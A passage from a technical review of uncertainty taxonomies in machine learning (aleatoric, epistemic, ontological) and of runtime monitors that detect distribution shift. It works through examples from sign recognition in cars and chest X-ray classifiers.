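*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) uses "model" more broadly, to mean everything the development organisation believes about the car and its surroundings. This includes the organisation's diagrams and failure analyses as well as the neural network.

They illustrate their three kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer could calculate the orbits from Newton's laws, or could record the positions many times and work out the probability of finding a planet in a given region. The probabilistic model leaves the exact position at any moment uncertain, and they call this uncertainty aleatory, the engineers' usual spelling of "aleatoric". Uncertainty is epistemic when the observer has too few records to know the probabilities well, or when the calculation treats the planets as perfect points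 but they are actually lumpy.

Neither model accounts for a third planet that disturbs the orbits. In this classification, ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model omits something relevant.

In their road example, a classifier's developers planned only for cars and pedestrians. An assumed 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. That last 10% represents the ontological uncertainty. When the object is a car, the classifier outputs "car" with probability 0.9, "pedestrian" with 0.005 and "none" with 0.045. The engineers can't say how the remaining 0.05 divides between "car" and "pedestrian", so they enter it as "car/pedestrian". The chance of a correct answer is therefore between 0.9 and 0.95, and further observation could narrow that interval.

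The row for an unknown object gives 0.2 for "car/pedestrian" and 0.7 for "none". These add up to 0.9 and the other entries are zero, so the row presumably contains an error. Using the figures as printed, the object is of an unknown kind about 63% of the time when the classifier outputs "none". Up to 2% of all objects would be unknown ones that the classifier took for a car or a pedestrian.

An engineer who writes "unknown object, 10%" is arguably no longer completely ignorant, because the engineer knows that such objects exist but not what they are. This would fit Gansch and Adee's definition of epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that one is aware of. They admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they treat an inaccurate model as an epistemic problem and an incorrect one as an ontological problem. Their formal measure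 is conditional entropy, roughly the information about the real system that the model lacks, but they apply it to both kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

They group the countermeasures under four headings, which they adapt from an older taxonomy of faults:

- Prevention means avoiding uncertainty, for example with a simpler architecture or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).
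- Removal means finding and reducing it, through safety analysis during development and observation in the field after release.
- Tolerance means coping with it in operation, for example with overlapping sensors or components that detect their own uncertainty.
- Forecasting means estimating how much is left, to help decide whether to release the product.

A runtime monitor is a form of tolerance. Gansch and Adee would try prevention first, but they accept that a car on public roads also needs tolerance. They doubt that tolerance can do much about ontological uncertainty, because engineers can only build in what they know. They prefer to address ontological uncertainty by observing the system in use and extending the model.

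### Following the uncertainty through the data

In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Cornelia Gruber and colleagues keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but doubt that they cover everything. Writing as statisticians, they define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(*Y* | *x*), the variance of the answer *Y* given the input *x*, and epistemic uncertainty as all other uncertainty. They then follow the data from collection to deployment and identify sources of uncertainty: unrecorded variables, errors in the inputs and labels, missing records, and changes between training and use.

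The unrecorded variables show why two words may not be enough. If *Z* is such a variable, then

Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*, *Z*)] + E[(E(*Y* | *x*, *Z*) − E(*Y* | *x*))²],

where E stands for an average and the outer averages run over the values that *Z* can take for this input. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew *Z*. The second comes from not knowing it.

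For the speed-limit sign with the hidden digit, 30, 50 and 80 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 364. Suppose half of these signs stand in towns, where the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and half stand outside towns, where they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The variance is then 64 in towns and 376 outside, an average of 220. The other 144 comes from not knowing whether the sign is in a town. An engineer who has only the picture would class all 364 as aleatoric, but one who also has a map could remove 144 of it.

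In this example, a model without the map overstates the uncertainty in towns and slightly understates it elsewhere (364 instead of 376). Gruber and colleagues show that this can happen in general, so leaving out a variable can make a model overconfident about some inputs.

Gruber and colleagues also use omitted variables to dispute the common view that developers can ignore error from the choice of model if the model is flexible enough, as a deep network is. They attribute this view to Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, among others, and reply that it assumes all the relevant variables are available and measured without error.

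### A label that depends on the model

Structural engineers reached a similar conclusion earlier. In a 2009 paper, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the modeller's choice of model and on the purpose of the analysis. Gansch and Adee follow them in calling aleatory uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of probabilistic model.

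Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who measured a die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result of the roll, the usual example of pure chance. The uncertainty is aleatoric in a model that lacks those measurements, and adding them removes it.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds also mix. Engineers treat the wind on a building as random, but they estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is itself epistemic and improves with more data. Li and colleagues conclude from the 2009 paper that engineers must be very clear about their assumptions.

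Even if the label is a choice, it can affect decisions. PNNL, an American national laboratory, tested whether an analysis of nuclear plant safety margins still supported the same conclusions after its inputs were reclassified. The models in this field are mostly deterministic, and it is hard to say which inputs are aleatory. According to *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), the conclusions are unlikely to be robust to such changes in general.

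The label can matter partly because it carries assumptions about dependence. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of misreading a certain sign. If the errors are random and independent, about ten cars will misread it. But if the 0.1% is the engineers' doubt about whether the shared network ever learned the sign, then either no car misreads it or all 10,000 do. A passenger in one car faces the same risk in both cases, but in the second the fleet's operator faces a 0.1% chance that every car fails.

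Engineers can therefore find the distinction useful without believing that it describes the world. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews guidelines for estimating earthquake hazard that require analysts to handle epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately throughout. The guidelines also state that the terms don't imply fundamentally different kinds of uncertainty.

### Four hard cases

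The table applies each scheme to four problems the sign camera might have. Kläs himself treats changes to road signs as a matter of scope, but most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Domain, epistemic, aleatoric | Kläs and Vollmer | Gansch and Adee | Gruber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in front of the camera | Domain if the training pictures had no fog; aleatoric if the fog hides the answer | Data quality | Aleatory or epistemic if the developers modelled fog; ontological if they didn't | Error in the input, which adds to aleatoric uncertainty |
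| A sign type introduced after training | Domain, if the sign looks new | Scope compliance | Ontological | Change between training and deployment |
| A worn sensor | Domain if the pictures look unusual; otherwise possibly none | Data quality | Epistemic if the developers expected wear; otherwise ontological | Error in the input that has changed since training |
| A sign on which human labellers disagree | Aleatoric | Model fit | Aleatory if the model treats labels as random; epistemic if there is a right answer to find | Error in the label, or an omitted variable |

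The entries for Kläs and Vollmer depend on how the developers wrote down the scope, although they look the most definite. Fog is a data-quality problem if the scope includes all weather, but it puts the car outside its scope if that scope is limited to clear days. The Gansch and Adee entries depend on what the developers had thought of, so two companies with identical cameras could classify the same fog differently.

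### Noise in the inputs

Brando and colleagues assume that noise in the inputs is negligible, so a worn sensor may not show up in any of their three terms. Kläs allows for this noise, as do Gruber and colleagues. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) also allows for it, treating measurement error in new inputs as a separate source of uncertainty. It lists four others: errors in the training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, and the estimates of its parameters.

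This disagreement affects the choice of monitor. Suppose a medical test counts as positive above 5.0. A sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a reading of 4.9. The reading is ordinary, and every model in an ensemble might output "negative" with high confidence. But if the errors follow a bell curve and true values near 5.0 are about equally common, the chance that the true value is above 5.0 is about 31%.

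A monitor that used the sensor's known error could catch such a case. It would draw many plausible true values around 4.9, run the model on each and count how often the answer changes. Kläs considers this method, called forward uncertainty propagation, suitable for structured data from calibrated sensors, but warns that computing time may limit its use. The method is also hard to apply to a camera, because nobody has a simple error distribution for all the pixels of a foggy picture.

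Kläs suggests measuring the quality of pictures. Low resolution suggests that a network's answer is less reliable, even though knowing the resolution doesn't help the network recognise the sign. Many training methods discard such information because it doesn't improve the predictions. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about any variable that affects only the spread of the answers. Kläs therefore considers using one model for the answer and another for its uncertainty. In fog, this would mean measuring visibility and looking up how often the classifier fails at that level, instead of relying on the classifier's own scores.

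This requires enough labelled pictures from bad conditions, which Kläs says are rare in a representative sample and hard to collect. Developers can generate artificial fog, but the error rates then depend on how realistic the fog is.

A worn sensor may need yet another kind of monitor. If the sensor loses a little contrast every month, no single picture will look unusual, so the monitor would have to compare the average contrast of recent pictures with the average at release, or periodically check the camera against a reference target.

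Bilson and colleagues' two case studies suggest that keeping all these sources apart is harder in a neural network. They used a simple statistical model for land cover in satellite images and represented four of the five sources explicitly. For heart-rhythm data, they used a neural network and a method that captures uncertainty from both the data and the model but doesn't explicitly model the separate sources.

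### Categories missing from the model

If a new type of sign looks new, whether it counts as a domain, scope or ontological problem is mostly a matter of terminology, because a monitor for unfamiliar inputs is the obvious choice in each case. Kläs recommends novelty detection for scope boundaries that nobody considered at design time, and these are close to what Gansch and Adee mean by ontological uncertainty.

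The schemes lead to different monitors when a new sign resembles an old one, or when an old sign acquires a new meaning. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A monitor that checks only images could miss some of those changes, but if the scope includes a date, the system can check that too. Taken literally, Kläs's example scope expired at the end of 2016, so a monitor that enforced it would have rejected every sign from 1 January 2017 onward. A more practical monitor might compare the date of the training data with an official list of changes and reject only the signs affected.

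A rare category also differs from a missing one. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities, plus some elephants and giraffes from a zoo, and then takes it on safari. Elephants are now much more common than in training, but the correct label for a picture of an elephant hasn't changed. With unlimited training data, the change in frequency would do no harm. Zebras would be a problem however many pictures she had collected, because the training data contained none.

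A monitor that scores how rare a picture was in training might reject both the elephant and the zebra. Rejecting the elephant would be a false alarm if the classifier recognised it, but rejecting the zebra would be justified because "zebra" is not among the possible answers. Calling the zebra a case of ontological uncertainty marks this difference but doesn't provide a monitor that can detect it. The distinction does affect what the developer should do next, since more pictures of elephants would help the classifier but the zebra needs a new category.

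### Cause or remedy

When labellers disagree about a sign, the schemes differ on whether to classify the uncertainty by its cause or its remedy. Kläs and Vollmer's layers and the sources that Gruber and colleagues list classify it by cause. The usual distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is based on remedy, because it depends on whether more data or a better model would help. Gansch and Adee define their kinds of uncertainty by what the model lacks, but they justify a separate ontological kind by arguing that it needs different countermeasures.

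Disagreement between labellers can look random when it has a fixable cause. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned occupations to standard categories. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% at one and 84% at another. Part of the disagreement therefore came from local habits rather than the job descriptions. If the institute were an input to the model, that part of the aleatoric uncertainty would disappear.

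To see the effect on a monitor, suppose a picture clearly shows a sign that means "stop", but 30% of the labellers used an outdated handbook and chose something else. Gruber and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question, the probability a model learns is the true probability, plus the probability of a false "yes" label, minus the probability of a false "no" label. In this example, the model learns a probability of 1 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "stop". More labels from the same people would not change the result.

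If the other 0.3 all goes to one sign, the entropy of the scores is 0.88 bits, and a monitor that rejects everything above 0.5 bits would raise a false alarm at every such sign. A picture that really was ambiguous in the same proportions would get the same scores, but rejecting it would be right. Classifying the case as model fit, aleatoric uncertainty or label error does not change the choice of monitor. The developer can find out which signs have bad labels only by checking the labelling records, and only if they contain every vote. Developers often keep only the majority's answer. That would have been the right label in this case, but discarding the other votes also hides the disagreement on signs that really are ambiguous.

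## Domain uncertainty and its monitors

A monitor for domain uncertainty compares inputs with other inputs, so it does not need the correct answers, which are unavailable on the road. This makes domain uncertainty the easiest of the three kinds to monitor. It is much less clear how many of a component's errors such a monitor will catch.

### How an input leaves the known domain

The clearest case of domain uncertainty is a breach of the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD is limited to daylight and the car is driving at midnight, every image is outside it, whatever the image shows. The developers wrote the boundary down, so checking it doesn't require the training data.

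An input can also satisfy the specification but look different from the training images. Engineers call it covariate shift when the appearance changes but the content doesn't. Ferreira and colleagues trace such shifts to faulty sensors, which add noise or displace pixels, and to outside conditions such as fog or dusk.

Semantic shift is a change in content, but researchers define its scope differently. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the term to new kinds of object, new attributes of known kinds and unusual interactions between objects. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for an object whose correct label is not among the model's categories, and reserve "semantic shift" for known kinds of object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when a pedestrian detector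 was trained on summer pictures.

The narrower usage is more helpful for choosing a fallback. A noise filter or a backup camera may make a foggy picture usable, but neither will help with the truck. Every answer the model can give for a novel object is wrong, so the fallback must not depend on getting a better answer from the same model.

A monitor that only compares images with other images cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, such as when an existing sign is given a new legal meaning. To detect such a change, the operator needs correct answers, even if they arrive late, or notice from an outside source.

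Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD because developers are supposed to collect data that represent the ODD, though they admit that nothing guarantees this. When they checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against their own specification for a landing system, only 7,868 (64%) met it. A monitor that learned what is normal from the whole dataset would have treated the other 36% as normal too.

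### Rules and limits

An ODD check on the landing system compares sensor readings with written bounds. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, with a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side, and its other angles have similar bounds. Satellite navigation could supply the position, and inertial sensors could supply the attitude. Engineers can verify such a rule as they would ordinary software, and Dario and colleagues point out that it can also be certified.

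The landing specification also requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset has no record of the weather, so Dario and colleagues could check only the aircraft's position and angles.

The next monitor, which Dario and colleagues adapt from earlier work in aviation, gets some of the missing information from the picture itself. It computes four numbers for every training picture: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (here a measure of the spread of pixel values) and the amount of edge detail. The developers fit a curve to the training values of each number and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the rarest 1%. In operation, the monitor computes the same four numbers for each new picture and rejects the picture if any number is outside its limits.

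Four strict checks add up to a less strict monitor than one might expect. Suppose that each check rejects 1% of normal inputs and that the checks are independent. A normal picture passes all four with probability

0.99⁴ = 0.961,

so the monitor rejects 3.9% of normal pictures. For a car that passes 200 signs a day, this is about eight rejections a day on perfectly ordinary roads. If the classifier is right 99.5% of the time, nearly all of them are false alarms. If the developers cut off 1% at both ends of each range, each check rejects 2% and the four together reject 7.8%. To keep the total at 1%, each check could reject only about 0.25%.

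The checks are unlikely to be independent in practice. A hazy picture tends to have both weak colours and few edges, so the same pictures fail several checks at once. If each of the four checks flags 1% of normal pictures, together they flag between 1% and 4%. The developers can measure this total by running all four checks on normal pictures kept out of the fitting.

These limits are best at detecting changes in appearance. Ferreira and colleagues judge that classical image processing detects sensor defects and changes in light or weather well, but misses new kinds of object and subtle changes in content. An overturned truck photographed at noon would pass all four checks, and so would a picture in which each number is ordinary but the combination is strange.

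### Distances and reconstructions

A monitor can measure all the properties together to catch strange combinations. These properties are usually features, the numbers that the neural network's intermediate layers compute from a picture. The developers store the features of the training pictures, and the monitor measures how far a new picture's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis distance does this with the average of the training features, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. For a new picture with features *z*, the squared distance is

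*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. With more, it also takes the correlations between features into account. For example, if two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, a picture with the features (2, 2) is at a distance of about 2.1, and one with (2, −2) is at about 8.9. The second is much farther away because the two features nearly always rise and fall together, even though each feature is two standard deviations from its average in both pictures. Separate limits of three standard deviations on each feature would accept both pictures, while a limit of 3 on the Mahalanobis distance would reject the second.

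The formula suits training features that form one rounded cloud. A classifier's features usually form one cloud per class, so a common version computes an average for each class and uses the distance to the closest one. A nearest-neighbour monitor does not require the features to form a particular shape. It finds the stored training pictures whose features are closest to those of the new picture and rejects the new picture if they are far away. This takes more memory and computing time. A monitor that needs less of both records the lowest and highest value of each feature in training, which together form a box, and rejects any picture whose features fall outside it.

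Dario and colleagues object to calling any of these a monitor of the input. Features reflect both the picture and the network's interpretation of it, so an alarm doesn't show whether the picture is strange or the network has misread it. They would reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that look only at the input. Their objection also applies to thresholds on softmax scores and to using ensemble disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The cause of an alarm hardly matters for deciding whether a car should brake, but an engineer needs to know it to fix the problem.

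An autoencoder can monitor pictures without using the classifier. It is a separate network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. Developers train it on ordinary pictures, so it learns to rebuild those well and may do badly on anything else. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the rebuilt pixels are typically off by 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025. If they are off by 0.2, it is 0.04, sixteen times as large, so the monitor can reject the picture. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have used reconstruction errors to predict when a simulated car would misbehave in unexpected weather.

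Ferreira and colleagues think autoencoders are more likely than simple image statistics to detect changes of content, but they worry that an autoencoder may generalise differently from the classifier it monitors. It might reconstruct a zebra quite well using stripes and legs learned from other animals, even though the classifier has no category for zebras. It might also reconstruct a cluttered background badly when the sign in front of it is easy to read.

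These methods have no settled ranking. Ferreira and colleagues report conflicting experiments, and a benchmark in which several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### A monitor trained on degraded pictures

A large distance or reconstruction error doesn't show how much an unfamiliar input will harm the classifier's performance. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) deliberately degrade images and measure how much the classifier's performance drops.

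They took a classifier of speed-limit signs with an accuracy of 98% and the 4,110 pictures in its test set. To each picture they applied five strengths of haze and five of blur, counting "none" as one strength in both cases. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 pictures. The haze blends each pixel value *x* with a uniform colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*.

With white haze of strength *ε* = 0.4, for example, a black pixel (0) becomes 0.4 and a white one (1) stays at 1, so the contrast falls to 60%.

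Vardal and colleagues then ran the classifier on all 25 versions of the test set and gave each version a safety level according to the classifier's accuracy on it. At 70% or more, the car could drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it would have to limit its speed, which would give it more time to gather pictures of each sign. Below 40%, it would have to stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen versions fell into the top level, seven into the middle and three into the bottom. They also trained a second network to predict the level from a single picture, and it was right for 92% of the held-out pictures.

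The monitor's 92% is less impressive given that always answering "normal" would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 versions had that label. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the pictures before dividing them into training and test sets. Because each original picture occurs in 25 versions, nearly every sign in the test set must also have been in the training set with a different mixture of haze and blur. The test therefore shows that the monitor can recognise familiar strengths of artificial haze and blur on familiar signs. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and a greasy lens may blur only one corner of the picture. Vardal and colleagues leave such uneven effects to later work.

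The labels also describe conditions, not the classifier's predictions. In a version where the classifier misreads a quarter of the signs, a perfect monitor would still label every picture "normal". Such a monitor is adequate for deciding how fast to drive over the next kilometre, but it can't identify which sign the classifier is about to misread. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk pictures before giving a warning, which would mean monitoring a stream of pictures rather than each one separately.

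### Comparing a window with the training data

Some changes, such as a rise in the share of snow-covered signs, can be detected only across a group of inputs. A stream monitor collects recent inputs in a window and tests whether the window could plausibly have come from the training distribution.

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal of this kind in safety engineering. During development, engineers store statistics of the trusted training data for each class. In operation, the monitor collects inputs in a buffer and computes the same statistics. If the distance between the two sets of statistics is small, the system keeps using the classifier. Otherwise, it switches to an alternative or alerts a person. Since true labels aren't available in operation, the monitor groups the new inputs by the class that the model predicted and compares each class separately.

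The statistics are empirical cumulative distribution functions. For any value *v* of a property such as brightness, the function *F*(*v*) is the share of pictures with a value of *v* or less, so it climbs from 0 to 1 as *v* increases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two such curves:

*D* = max over *v* of |*F*(training)(*v*) − *F*(window)(*v*)|.

SafeML offers other distances, including the Wasserstein distance, which measures the area between the curves and so reflects how far the values have moved.

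Even two samples from the same source have slightly different curves, so the monitor needs a threshold for *D*. With *n* pictures from training and *m* in the window, the standard large-sample approximation at the 5% level is

*D* > 1.358 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)).

With 100 pictures in each sample, the threshold is 1.358 × √0.02, or about 0.19. With 1,000 in each, it is 1.358 × √0.002, or about 0.06.

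For the sign camera, the best case for a brightness test is that every snow-covered sign is brighter than every clean one. In that case, if snow covers 1% of the signs in training and 20% in a northern winter, the gap between the curves is 0.19. This is at the threshold for 100 pictures, so the test has roughly an even chance of detecting the change. With 1,000 pictures it would almost certainly detect it, but collecting that many takes five days at 200 signs a day.

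A milder winter is harder to detect. If snow covers 5% of the signs, the gap is only 0.04, and both samples need about 2,300 pictures before the threshold falls that low. The car needs nearly twelve days to pass that many signs. During that time, with the error rates from the earlier snow example, the network's failure rate is about 0.3%, three times the rate in testing.

Using far more training pictures than the window holds lowers the thresholds to about 0.14 for a window of 100 and 0.04 for one of 1,000, because almost all the chance variation then comes from the window. The wait for the mild winter would still be about six days.

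At the 5% level, one window in twenty triggers an alarm when nothing has changed, so a monitor that runs once a day raises about 18 false alarms a year. If it tests four independent properties at that level, it raises a false alarm on 19% of days. The usual correction divides the 5% among the tests, but this raises each threshold and delays detection further. Because successive camera frames are not independent, a window of them can also look quite unlike the training set on a normal drive.

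### What SafeML's distances predict

Aslansefat and colleagues tried to use the distance to estimate a classifier's accuracy as well as to detect change. One of their artificial datasets had two features and two classes in the XOR pattern, in which diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. For four kinds of classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave a conservative estimate of about 93%, while each classifier's lowest measured accuracy over ten rounds was between 97% and nearly 100%.

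A fifth classifier, linear discriminant analysis, separates classes with a straight line, which can't work on an XOR pattern. It was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in its worst round. Its estimated accuracy was 77% with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and 99% with a distance that combined the Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling measures. The inputs came from the same source as the training data, so there was little shift to detect, even though the model misclassified many of them.

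The original SafeML gave no guidance on window size or threshold. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) addresses both. On artificial driving data, a standard statistical calculation gave a required window of 120 samples. The paper's own method, which resamples the data without assuming the shape of the distribution, gave 140. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Developers build batches with a rising share of unfamiliar inputs, record the distance and error rate for each batch, and fit a curve that converts distance into expected error rate. An operator could then accept less uncertainty near a school than on an empty road.

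Kläs's institute helped to develop SafeML and has demonstrated it on real pictures. In Part 1 of Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components*, blurred, fogged or otherwise corrupted test pictures of traffic signs were further from the training set than clean ones on every distance measure tried. Part 2 applies the new score to batches of 50 pictures. Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of photographed house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. The high score is correct for the house numbers because none of them is a traffic sign, so every answer the model gives is wrong.

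A second demonstration, using a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, is harder to interpret. Batches from COCO scored at most 0.15, while batches from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, scored about 0.44. The scores clearly separate the two collections, but the detector may still find many of the people in Cityscapes. Fraunhofer IESE gives no measured accuracy on Cityscapes, so a score of 0.44 could accompany a detector that is failing badly or one that is working well.

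### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Hospitals provide a more realistic test because they store years of dated images with radiologists' reports. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in each image. In March 2020, COVID-19 brought in many patients with a previously uncommon pattern of lung changes, while visits for other diseases fell.

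One monitor compressed each image with an autoencoder, one used only the classifier's outputs, and a third combined the two. Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them. They compared the periods using maximum mean discrepancy, a test that measures the difference between two sets of points with many dimensions. If too few patients came in, they lengthened the period until there were enough images.

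The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly stable throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks patients, so the number of wrong diagnoses at a fixed threshold can rise while AUROC stays the same. The stable average therefore doesn't show that the drift was too harmless to justify an alarm.

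Kore and colleagues then created artificial drifts of known size by drawing a chosen share of the newer sample from a single group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined monitor detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an addition of patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The younger patients made up 6% of the original population, so a 5% addition nearly doubles their share, whereas a 30% addition of patients over 65 raises theirs from 62% to about 73%. They considered rarity as an explanation, but it didn't hold for every group. Added inpatients were easier to detect than added outpatients, even though inpatients were the largest class.

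Sample size had a strong effect here too. The monitor with 4,000 images detected the addition of male patients only when it reached 40%, and with 500 images it never did. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies the control charts used in factory inspection to medical images, and simulates two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. At that rate, collecting 4,000 images takes 40 days. Its experiments include a change from adult to child patients and a change from one public X-ray collection to another, both far more drastic than a gradual change in the patient mix.

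In other hospital data, drift coincided with a loss of accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's equipment, and the *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) fell from 0.41 to below 0.001. A switch to images from the emergency department had a weaker effect (*p* = 0.05). The network's AUROC fell in every case tested.

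Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm is useful even when measured performance looks stable, because the measurement itself may be out of date. Suppose a hospital's classifier is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and reviewers check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients. They measure an accuracy of 89%. If the mix reverses, the true accuracy falls to 81%, but the reviewers keep measuring 89% until someone notices the change. The hospital can use the monitor to decide when to pay for new labels, without needing it to identify wrong diagnoses.

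### Detectable changes that do no harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) devised a way to create drift that is certain to be harmless. A network's final layer computes its outputs as weighted sums of the features. If an output is the sum of two features, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other moves the features a long way but leaves the output unchanged. The chest X-ray classifiers they studied have 1,024 features and 18 outputs, so the features can move in over a thousand independent directions without affecting any output.

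They shifted the features of two classifiers along such directions, at three strengths each. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor of five of the outputs raised none. The feature alarms correctly indicated that the features had shifted, but they were useless as warnings of errors.

They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, adding noise or covering part of the picture. With windows of 200 images, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 windows, so the feature monitor's high rate doesn't come from a loose threshold.

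Badea and colleagues then tested whether the size of the signal could predict the harm. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The feature signals did no better than a baseline that always guessed the average harm seen in other conditions. The best signal, the shift in the average output probabilities, had less than half the baseline's error. When harm was measured as a loss of AUROC, however, a feature signal predicted it best. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing what to monitor.

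Both classifiers performed below the minimum that Badea and colleagues had set for their study, and the image changes were artificial. Two other networks that met a minimum standard gave the same result for the harmless changes, as expected from the algebra.

### Right on strange inputs, wrong on familiar ones

These experiments support an objection from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for this. The two tasks differ because networks often generalise to unfamiliar inputs, and they make mistakes on familiar ones.

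They call the set of inputs on which a particular model *f* is correct its scope:

scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) is the correct answer for *x*}.

An ideal monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside this set. Retraining the network changes the set, and so the ideal monitor, while the boundary of the training distribution depends only on the data.

That boundary is also hard to find. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the pictures stop belonging to the training distribution. They also cite work showing that for data with as many dimensions as images, even ordinary test pictures lie outside the region that the training pictures span, so strictly speaking only the training pictures are certain to be inside.

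To separate the objection from the flaws of existing detectors, they simulated a perfect one. They knew which set each picture came from, so they could reject every picture from an unfamiliar set and none from the original test set. They did this for 27 unfamiliar sets and two network designs, or 54 combinations. The unfamiliar sets covered new classes, changed appearance and adversarial attacks (alterations designed to fool the network).

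Their brightness figures show how the perfect detector fails. The network makes 63 errors on 1,000 ordinary pictures and 448 on 1,000 pictures at the third level of brightness, where its accuracy is 55.2%. The perfect detector rejects all the brightened pictures, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%. It also rejects 552 correct predictions, so 55% of its rejections are false alarms.

The network's prediction is always wrong when an input belongs to a new class, so rejecting that input is never a false alarm. The median share of errors caught was still below 93%, because the detector accepts every error on a familiar picture. Results were worse for inputs whose appearance had changed and for adversarial attacks.

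The figure for new classes also depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains, and such inputs may be rare in operation. If 1% of inputs belong to new classes and the network misclassifies 6.3% of the rest, new classes account for 10 errors in every 1,000 inputs and familiar classes for about 62. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would then catch about 14% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking often depended on whether they scored the detectors on finding unfamiliar inputs or on finding errors. The box monitor, for instance, clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the usual test of finding unfamiliar inputs. They recommend scoring monitors on errors and including unfamiliar inputs in the test set. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, adopts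 the same standard.

The change of aim also suggests a small improvement to the monitors, which is to leave out the training pictures that the network misclassified. One of the networks in the experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a box drawn around all the training features has to be large enough to include them. When Guérin and colleagues left the misclassified pictures out, the box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and the share of rejections that were errors hardly changed.

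### The precautionary reply

Under this objection, rejecting a correct prediction is simply a loss. A safety engineer may reply that, on the available evidence, a correct answer outside the tested conditions is luck, and that a system should not depend on luck. Dario and colleagues take this view of the ODD. They acknowledge that a model may generalise beyond it but exclude those cases because nobody should give the model such inputs.

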